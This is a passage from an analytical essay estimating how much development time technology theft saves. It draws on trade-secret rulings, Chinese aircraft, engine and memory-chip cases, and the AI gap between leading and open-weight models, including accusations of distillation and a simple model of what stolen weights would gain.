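Tribunals have some advantages over historians. They can order companies to hand over internal documents, and experts on each side have a strong incentive to find mistakes in the other side's estimate. Witnesses also testify under oath soon after the events, whereas historians of the Soviet bomb had to work from memories several decades old. In the battery case, the proceedings showed how much Kohl's estimate depended on knowing the secrets in advance.

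But a tribunal also has to be fair to the victim, which raises its estimates. In the sausage casing case, the U.S. International Trade Commission refused to consider how quickly Viscofan could have replaced the secrets after using them for years, because it thought doing so would reward the theft. An accused firm claiming independent development also bears a "heavy burden" of proof, as the Commission noted in the botulinum case. A ban also has to deter other firms. The 25-year order, the longest of the six, came in another case where the accused had destroyed evidence.

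The orders for sausage casings, railway wheels, rubber resins and car batteries all last ten years, which also looks suspicious. These technologies have little in common, so it would be a coincidence if each took a rival exactly that long to develop. Earlier orders probably influence what owners ask for and what the Commission considers reasonable.

The cases that reach the Commission are not typical thefts either. American law does not protect information that competitors can readily obtain by proper means, so a tribunal should not have to estimate a head start for anything easy to imitate. The owners also thought the American market valuable enough to justify years of litigation. At Mansfield's average of 70 per cent, an innovation that takes ten years to imitate lawfully would have taken its owner about 14 years to develop (10 ÷ 0.70). Some industrial processes take that long, especially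 when a firm improves them gradually, but most new products probably do not.

One bias makes the estimates too short, because the Commission counts only trade secrets, while a thief can also benefit from unprotected material in the same files, such as a ready-made selection of the right published methods. But most of the errors seem likely to make the estimates too long. The ten-year orders are best read as upper limits for technologies that are unusually hard to copy. The 21 months for the botulinum process, which came from the owner's side after a full hearing, is probably a better guide to how much time a competent rival gains from stealing a single manufacturing process.

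## Theft and imitation in Chinese industry since 2000

Foreign governments and companies have accused Chinese organisations of stealing technology in many industries, and China has caught up in several of them. These facts alone are little help in estimating how much time theft saved, because over the same years Chinese firms also bought foreign machines, formed joint ventures, hired foreign engineers and spent heavily on research. The most useful cases have dates for both the theft and the product that followed.

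| Product and milestone | Leader | China | Lag | Status of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy military transport, first flight | C-17, 1991 | Y-20, 2013 | 21 years | Theft admitted in court, use in the aircraft not proven |
| Stealth fighter, in service | F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | About 12 years | Theft admitted in court, use in the aircraft not proven |
| Current single-aisle airliner, in service | Airbus A320neo, 2016 | C919, 2023 | 7 years | Some convictions, benefit to the Chinese engine alleged |
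| 18-nanometre-class memory chips, in production | Samsung, 2016 | CXMT, 2019 or 2023 | 3 to 7 years | Former Samsung staff convicted |
| Extreme-ultraviolet chip machine, prototype | ASML, 2001 | Shenzhen laboratory, 2025 | About 24 years | Press reports of hiring and copying, no court finding |

The Chinese government denies stealing technology for its companies. In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama each promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The promise did not cover weapons. In a 2018 white paper, the Chinese government credited the country's technical progress to the work of its own people and described technology transfer in joint ventures as voluntary.

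### Military aircraft

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, admitted conspiring with Chinese military officers who hacked American defence contractors. A federal court sentenced him to 46 months in prison in 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that two hackers directed by Su took about 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 transport, including detailed drawings and measurements of the wings and fuselage. They also took data on the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters.

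China's heavy transport, the Y-20, first flew in January 2013. The hackers reached the C-17 files in about 2010, roughly three years after China began the project, so the files probably came too late to set the basic design. They could still have helped with details and testing. The Y-20 took between five and six years from go-ahead to first flight, and the C-17 took about six from its main development contract. As with the Tu-4, the follower was hardly quicker than the original builder, though China had much less experience with large aircraft. The first Y-20s flew with Russian engines.

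The stolen data has a weaker link to the J-20 stealth fighter, which first flew in January 2011. The J-20's layout differs from the F-22's (it has small wings near the nose, for example), so its airframe isn't a copy. The stolen data may have helped with less visible things, such as coatings, sensors or the choice of what to test, but nobody has published evidence of this or an estimate of the years saved.

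### The C919 and its engine

The C919 is a single-aisle airliner built by the state-owned company COMAC. COMAC signed a deal for the plane's engine with CFM International, a joint venture between GE and the French firm Safran. Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner* describes a hacking campaign against the aircraft's suppliers that began almost immediately after the deal. The account comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, which named the hackers Turbine Panda.

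Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into Safran, GE, Honeywell and other suppliers, according to Computing's *Cyber espionage campaign helped China acquire intellectual property behind C919 airplane*. Insiders helped with some of the break-ins. At Safran's site in Suzhou, an employee recruited as a spy installed malware from a USB drive (Roll Call, 2019).

American prosecutors charged Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, along with a GE employee, a malware developer and others, according to My TechDecisions. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu of trying to steal GE's fan-blade technology. China's foreign ministry called the case a fabrication. The conviction doesn't establish what reached Chinese engine designers.

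Fortune (2019) reported that CrowdStrike thought it "highly likely" that the makers of the CJ-1000AX, a Chinese engine for the C919, had benefited from the theft. One reason was that the engine, unveiled in 2016, resembled CFM's in many ways, though resemblance is weak evidence of copying, as with the Tu-144.

The C919 entered service in May 2023 with CFM's engine, and the Chinese engine was still in testing in 2025, at least ten years after the reported thefts. Engineers can copy the shape of a turbine blade from stolen files, but they must still learn to cast blades that survive extreme heat for thousands of hours, and regulators require tests of the new engine. When the United States blocked engine exports to COMAC for a few weeks in 2025, the company still depended on foreign engines because no Chinese replacement was ready.

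### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in paint, paper and plastics. DuPont had been making it by a chloride process since the 1950s, while Chinese producers relied mainly on an older, dirtier method that uses sulphuric acid. In 2014 an American jury convicted Walter Liew, a consultant in California, of selling DuPont's secrets to companies controlled by the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker that wanted to build a large chloride plant. One of his helpers was a retired DuPont engineer. Pangang contested the charges against it, and in 2023 American appeal courts were still considering whether American courts could try a state-owned company.

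The basic chemistry had been public for decades, yet a buyer would still pay millions of dollars for plant drawings and an experienced engineer. This fits the managers' view that secrecy protects processes better than products. It also shows that a process can be hard to imitate long after it stops being new. China later became the world's largest producer of the pigment, but mostly by the sulphuric-acid method, so DuPont's secrets contributed little to the size of its industry.

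### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

The best-documented recent case concerns DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) over five years on a process for manufacturing 18-nanometre DRAM, and in 2016 became the first company to sell the chips. That year the city of Hefei set up ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), after a state-backed Chinese bid for the American chipmaker Micron failed.

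CXMT hired Samsung engineers at once. According to prosecutors, it first tried to make 18-nanometre chips in August 2016 from what these recruits could remember, but that was not enough. Investigators found that the next month a departing Samsung engineer surnamed Park copied a "process recipe plan" by hand onto 12 pages. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Blackmail, poaching and theft* explains that the plan gave the sequence, machines and operating conditions for some 600 manufacturing steps. In the earlier cases drawings failed without skilled people, but here skilled people also needed the document, because nobody can remember 600 sets of machine settings.

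Prosecutors also describe a plan called Project Hefei, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. CXMT would obtain the recipe by September 2016, finish its research in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips.) Prosecutors date its first successful mass production of this class of chip to 2023:

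planned catch-up time = August 2016 to August 2018 = 2 years

observed catch-up time = 2016 to 2023 = about 7 years

The delay may have been shorter than this suggests. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* dates CXMT's first production to 2019, and the trade press usually described those chips as 19-nanometre, close to Samsung's 18. If so, catching up took about three years, one more than planned. Either way, CXMT still had work to do in the factory after obtaining the stolen data. Yang (2025), in *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*, reports that, according to prosecutors, the company had to adjust the data to its own equipment and test the results.

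Prosecutors believe the thefts shortened CXMT's development, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?*, but they have estimated only the financial damage, not how much time CXMT saved. They estimate that Samsung lost about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*. They based this estimate on changes in market share, so it includes sales CXMT won through subsidies or low prices.

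Samsung's five years are also a poor counterfactual. Samsung was inventing the process, which takes longer than imitating it, but it also had decades of experience and working factories, which CXMT lacked. According to Tom's Hardware, a chipmaker takes three to five years to develop a new generation. A newcomer would presumably need longer, and a saving of a few years is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a narrower estimate.

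The courts have settled some of the facts. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced Kim, a former Samsung manager who became CXMT's head of development, to six years and four months in prison, after earlier sentences of seven and six years (The Straits Times, *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*). On 22 October 2026 the same court cut the sentence of Jeon, who had overseen equipment investment at CXMT, from seven years to five (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*). Interpol has issued a notice for Park, and a former Samsung executive and several team leaders are still on trial.

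CXMT declined to comment when prosecutors announced the charges in December 2025. The most damaging claims about its management come from Jeon, who testified that the company had no research facilities when it started and never intended to develop the technology itself. He also testified that its chief executive threatened to report the Korean engineers to their own government unless they handed over Samsung's recipes. Jeon had denied the charges throughout his first trial, and the appeal court counted his testimony in a related case in his favour, so he had something to gain by blaming his superiors. The documents and convictions are stronger evidence than his account of his superiors' motives.

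CXMT also had lawful sources of technology. It bought patents from a bankrupt German chipmaker and raised money from a national technology fund and large Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Chinese Company Taking On the World's Memory-Chip Giants*. CXMT says it spent 11 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) on research in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *CXMT completes engineering sample validation for sixth-generation DRAM technology platform*. That is more than Samsung spent on the whole 18-nanometre process, so a recipe from 2016 can explain only part of CXMT's present position.

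By the third quarter of 2026, CXMT had 9 per cent of world DRAM revenue. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that CXMT's manufacturing technology is at least three years behind the leaders, and one by Macquarie that it is about two generations behind. The lag has shrunk from seven years to perhaps three or four if CXMT first matched Samsung's 18-nanometre chips in 2023, but has hardly changed if it did so in 2019.

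Access to machines mattered as well. Fujian Jinhua, another state-backed DRAM maker founded in 2016, was preparing for production when the United States cut it off from American equipment in October 2018. The loss of suppliers stopped Jinhua, even though it had a factory and designs from its Taiwanese partner, UMC. American prosecutors accused Jinhua of stealing Micron's designs. UMC pleaded guilty to a trade-secret charge in 2020, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

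### The extreme-ultraviolet prototype

CXMT now faces a similar limit. The leading DRAM makers print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML may not export them to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype of such a machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had built it, partly by reverse engineering, and the project had bought parts from older ASML machines second-hand. The prototype could generate the light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

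These claims come from unnamed sources describing a secret project, and no court has examined them. They mainly describe hiring and reverse engineering, which may be lawful unless the engineers took confidential files or broke their contracts. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but commercial chips made with its machines appeared only in 2019. If a Chinese machine made chips in 2030, it would have gone from prototype to production in five years, compared with eighteen for ASML. That would be much faster, although some of the difference would come from knowing that the method works.

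Chip factories in China do not yet seem to have benefited. In November 2026 CXMT still had no extreme-ultraviolet machines and could make chips only with processes that don't need them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

### Has complexity made imitation harder?

Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a rising country has an "advantage of backwardness", because it can use the leader's research without paying for it. Former American officials feared that hacking had made this even easier. In The Washington Post, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli quote Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, who warned of "the greatest transfer of wealth in history".

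Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the opposite has happened in advanced weapons. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Weapons have become vastly more complex since the late nineteenth century, with more components that must work together.
2. In a complex system, a very small flaw can cause the whole to fail, so builders need years of testing to find and remove flaws.
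3. Finding them takes specialised laboratories, suppliers and experience. A general industrial base is no longer enough.
4. Much of the necessary knowledge therefore lies in organisations and the people who work in them, where a hacker can't copy it.
5. These barriers have grown faster than globalisation and better communications have lowered others, so imitation no longer saves much time or money.

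They compare Germany's effort to match HMS Dreadnought with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Britain completed the Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within about three years. China was still struggling to match the American fighters decades after the Americans began work on them, despite espionage and much easier access to information than Germany had. In War on the Rocks, they add that advances in radar have left stealth aircraft with even less room for error.

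The second and fourth steps fit the evidence from other industries well. Soviet engineers found the simple Sidewinder missile much easier to copy than chips, and the C919's engine is similarly difficult to copy today. The historical comparison is weaker. Germany in 1906 was Britain's industrial equal and already built battleships, whereas China in 2000 was far behind the United States in aerospace. A strong follower would have caught up faster than a weak one in either period. Copying was also often slow before technology became so complex, as it was with the early textile mills.

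The cases can't establish the fifth step, because comparing lags doesn't show how long catching up would have taken without theft. China could be twelve years behind with the J-20 and still have saved three years by stealing data.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh soon published replies to the article, together with a response from Gilli and Gilli (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, in *Correspondence*). One point in dispute is whether a rising power needs to copy the leader's best weapon. China can threaten American ships and air bases with missiles, which may help it more militarily than a fighter as good as the F-22 would.

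Later events have also made the title look dated. By 2025 China had built hundreds of J-20s, replaced the early Russian engines with Chinese ones, and brought a second stealth fighter, the J-35, into service about ten years after the F-35. In December 2024 observers filmed two new tailless combat aircraft over Chinese cities, three months before the United States announced the contract for its own next fighter. Outsiders cannot measure how well these aircraft evade radar or how long their engines last, so the aircraft may still be inferior. But the argument that China can't steal its way to the top, as Gilli and Gilli put it to Gady (2019), did not rule out getting there through decades of practice, so China's progress since 2019 contradicts the article only if it is read as saying that the lead was safe.

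### Where China leads

Theft is a poor explanation for China's lead in most of the industries where it is now ahead. Chinese firms make most of the world's solar panels and electric-car batteries, and in 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD sold more fully electric cars than Tesla. The solar companies bought Western production machines and hired engineers who had trained abroad, then cut costs by building factories on a very large scale. Battery makers had subsidies and a protected home market. They could also use lithium iron phosphate, a battery chemistry that researchers in North America had developed, on easy terms within China. American prosecutors accused Chinese military hackers of a 2012 theft from the solar firm SolarWorld, but China was already the largest producer of solar panels by then.

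China acquired high-speed train technology through contracts. From 2004 the government bought trains from Kawasaki, Siemens and others on condition that they pass technology to local partners. Chinese factories were building licensed trains by 2007, and a family of Chinese-designed trains entered service in 2017. Kawasaki complained that its partner had gone beyond the licence, which the Chinese side denied. Although the suppliers handed over drawings, sent engineers and trained their partners' staff, it still took about ten years to get from licensed trains to the new designs.

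YMTC and CXMT allow a comparison within the memory chip industry. YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data without power, and ranked third in the world by shipments in the second quarter of 2026. It trails the leaders by about one generation, while CXMT, which makes DRAM, trails by about two. Since 2018, YMTC has made memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonded the wafers together. Samsung, one of the leaders, is paying to license YMTC's bonding patents, according to Korean press reports cited by The Korea Times. The comparison is only suggestive, because flash and DRAM pose different manufacturing problems.

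CXMT may soon show more clearly what it can do without a leader to copy. It has validated prototypes of a more compact memory cell, known as 4F², that none of its rivals yet sells. It says it has worked on the design since its founding, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Jeon's testimony that the company never meant to do its own research. CXMT plans to launch a first product by the end of 2026, though Nomura expects volume production only in 2027–28. Samsung is aiming for 2028. Micron has left the design off its plans because it doubts that smaller transistors would bring the promised gain, so CXMT could be first to sell the design without taking the technical lead. Macquarie estimates that CXMT's existing process yields only about 65 per cent as much memory per wafer as the leaders' best.

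## How far AI followers trail, and what theft and copying have contributed

CXMT trails the leading memory chip makers by about three years. In AI, the closest followers trail by months, and most of them are Chinese. American companies and officials say copying partly explains why the gap in AI is so short.

### What a follower can copy

A trained AI model consists mainly of its *model weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private ("closed") and let customers use the models over the internet. Other companies publish their weights, and anyone can run these *open-weight* models on their own machines and alter them, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

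*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods for training or running models more efficiently. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, so the copier needs only the answers any customer can get. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run models, and it comes from large numbers of specialised chips.

| What the follower obtains | What it gains | What it still needs |
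|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, as good as it was on the day of the copy | Compute to run it, and its own research to build the next one |
| Algorithmic secrets | Better models from the same compute, and fewer failed experiments | Compute, data and time for a full training run |
| Outputs, for distillation | Some of the leader's skills, at much lower cost | A decent model of its own, and continued access to the leader's |

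Model weights work unmodified for anyone with the right equipment, unlike almost anything taken in the earlier cases. Algorithmic secrets are more like DuPont's process for white pigment, which a buyer still had to turn into a working plant.

### The measured lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score. By that score, the best open-weight models trailed the leaders by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leaders had nothing significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. In October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

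The choice of method affects the estimated lag more than the change from three months to four. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers repeatedly resampled the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the leading model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

The measured lag also depends on which score is used as the milestone. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). It reached GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 did, but reached its own score only about five months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5,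 which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the leaders. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

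The other model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that was not the best of its time, so its lag there was longer than the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also warned that its findings did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

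Later tests suggest that they did not match it quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, was six to seven months behind the leaders. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. These tests differ from AISI's earlier ones, so they don't prove that the gap has widened again. The followers may be closer in ordinary commercial work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

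| What the test measures | Follower | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| General ability, Epoch AI | Chinese models, open or closed | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | Open-weight models | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
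| Cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | Open-weight models | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The third row comes from a separate comparison by Epoch AI, which found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. The Chinese lag may be longer than the open-weight lag partly because American companies, especially Meta, made some of the best open models in the early years.

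All these figures are for milestones that the follower has already reached. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60, and the lag on that score could not be known until an open model reached it.

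### Why the leaders may be further ahead

Outsiders can only compare models that companies have released. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. Even when they do, they may have used the model internally for months. Followers also have unreleased models, so the lead inside the laboratories is

private lead = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its own back

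Suppose the public lag is four months. If the leader tests its model privately for five months before release and the follower for only one, the private lead is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 months. Outsiders don't know the real numbers, but a leader that worries about misuse, or has no close rival, will probably wait longer to release its model than a follower trying to attract attention.

Test scores may also make the followers look closer than they are. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the most out of them. Overall, a public lag of six to eight months in late 2026 seems more realistic than the often-quoted three or four. The private lag is probably longer.

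### Known thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of scientists, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None seems to have come to light in the year since. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because thieves have no reason to announce it and victims may not know or may prefer to keep quiet. It also means that nobody can check estimates of what stolen weights are worth against a real case.

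The best-documented theft of AI technology concerned the computers that train the models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. According to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he took more than 1,000 files over about a year. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

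While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding had known or intended, when he took the files, that they would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five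 Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The convictions establish a theft, but there is no sign that it has saved anyone time. Zhisuan had proposed to build systems for training large models, but no machine based on Google's files is publicly known. Ding had both the documents and years of experience at Google, a combination that helped Pakistan with its centrifuges. But such a supercomputer also needs thousands of advanced chips, and a start-up with the designs still has to find someone to make or sell the chips.

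### Distillation

Most of the American complaints in 2026 were about distillation. By April, Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. In September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract hidden reasoning from its models. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

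American officials raised the complaint with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, and in September the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to an American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited changes in the model's architecture instead.

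Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it. Chinese companies are accused of doing it covertly and without permission. Among the older methods, it most resembles reverse engineering, but the owner of an AI model can watch how customers use it and cut them off, a limitation that the Sidewinder's copiers did not face.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for an article in The Straits Times. The documents show that distillation has moved from research into ordinary industrial use, with companies selling software to automate it. Much of this distillation is meant to produce small, cheap models for particular jobs, so it provides little evidence of how much the best Chinese models depend on American ones.

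Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate the benefit to a developer that wants to stay near the frontier. One piece of evidence comes from DeepSeek, which in 2025 used the outputs of its own R1 model to train several smaller models:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test (MATH) | Science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
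| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the weights a model uses at any one time. The students kept most of the teacher's skill in mathematics but lost much more of it in science, so an estimate based on one test can be badly wrong. Epoch AI also considered a model called Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Its developers used other techniques besides distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

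The amounts of data in the accusations are large enough to matter. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If the 200 million exchanges that Anthropic reported contained 1,000 tokens each, they would total 200 billion tokens. But we can't tell from the number of exchanges how many a developer used in training, or how much they improved the resulting model. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in portraying their rivals as copyists, and Moonshot has a commercial interest in denying that it copied.

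If distillation saves followers much time, blocking it should delay them, so the leaders' countermeasures offer a rough test. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, and an unnamed source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, so on this account the safeguards had delayed the model by perhaps a month. That is a small delay, but the safeguards were new and may not have blocked all distillation.

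Losing compute appears to be more serious than losing distillation. In November the United States began requiring licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A source cited by The Business Times said Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows *post-training*, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, while cutting off compute slows *pretraining*, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities. These are forecasts and anonymous accounts, but they fit the idea that distillation speeds up a step that is not usually the bottleneck for a large new model.

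### What followers gain lawfully

Followers also learn from leaders through published papers, open weights, hiring and conversations between researchers. A product launch shows them that an idea works. OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, o1, worked through problems step by step before answering. Within months, several other developers had similar models, some of which took several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information to work from.

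Such speed suggests that followers are often working on the same ideas before the leader releases anything. In Epoch AI's example, a final training run takes about three months. A follower that learned everything on release day and started training at once would therefore spend most of a four-month lag on the training run alone.

The leaders learn from the followers too. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and the big American companies can use them on far more chips. Researchers also move in both directions, but most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior scientists about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so any copying they have done, lawful or not, has not replaced their own research.

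Followers' main handicap is compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. To stay close, a follower must match the leader's abilities with much less compute, and how soon it can do that depends on how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Published estimates of this rate, called *catch-up efficiency*, range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 a year. The low estimates mainly cover better training methods. The high ones compare whole models with similar test scores, so they include everything else that helped the later model, such as better data and distillation.

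Two comparisons from Epoch AI's data show how widely such estimates can vary. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 6.4 times less training compute than the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. That implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, or a little more, because DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model. But in May 2025 an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched the three-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about eight times less compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 4,000 in a year (8 × 8 × 8 × 8), which is absurd. A single pair of models can't establish a general rate, especially when outsiders have to estimate the leader's compute.

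The measured lag gives another estimate. If a follower with a tenth of the compute matches the leader after seven months, then

catch-up efficiency = 10^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 52 times a year

which is near the top of the published range. At only 3 times a year, the same follower would take about 25 months. Since the measured lags are much shorter than that, followers must be gaining efficiency faster than the low estimates imply, unless the tests flatter them or the difference in compute for individual models is smaller than tenfold. Probably all three are partly true. The high estimates also describe followers that could read the leaders' papers, see their products and train on their outputs, so they overstate how quickly those followers would have caught up on their own.

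## What stolen weights or methods would do to a lead in AI

AI followers already trail the leaders by only months. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, so any estimate of how one would affect a lead rests on assumptions. Under the simplest assumptions, a stolen model would help a close follower only briefly and a distant follower for much longer.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

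The following calculation is the author's own. A follower trails the leader by L months, and both advance at the same steady pace. The follower steals the leader's newest model and needs d months to get it running. Its own researchers would have matched that model after L months anyway, so the stolen copy beats their work only from month d to month L:

duration of the gain = L − d

If a follower is four months behind the leader (L = 4) and needs one month to get a stolen model running (d = 1), the gain lasts three months. The follower's lag drops from four months to one when the copy starts working, then grows as the leader advances, and is back at four months four months after the theft. If the follower is 24 months behind (L = 24) and still needs one month to run the copy, the gain lasts 23 months. A follower that needs longer to run the stolen model than to match it independently gains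 nothing.

If the thief takes a model that the leader has not yet released, L is the private lead, which is probably longer than the public lag. The value of d is a guess. Outside companies run open-weight models on their own machines, which suggests that d could be short, but the publishers of those models want them to work elsewhere. In AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals an American company's best model. AI 2027 assumes in a footnote that, within about a month, the stolen model helps the Chinese project use its computers almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

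Suppose a follower steals the newest model every 12 months. If it makes no progress of its own, its lag is d months when each copy starts working and grows to d + 12 months just before the next copy does. The table shows this follower and three that do their own research as well as stealing, all with d = 1.

| Follower | Lag without theft | One theft helps for | Lag with a theft every year | Average lag with yearly theft |
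|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 4 | 4 months | 3 months | 1 to 4 months | 3.6 months |
| L = 8 | 8 months | 7 months | 1 to 8 months | 6 months |
| L = 24 | 24 months | 23 months | 1 to 13 months | 7 months |
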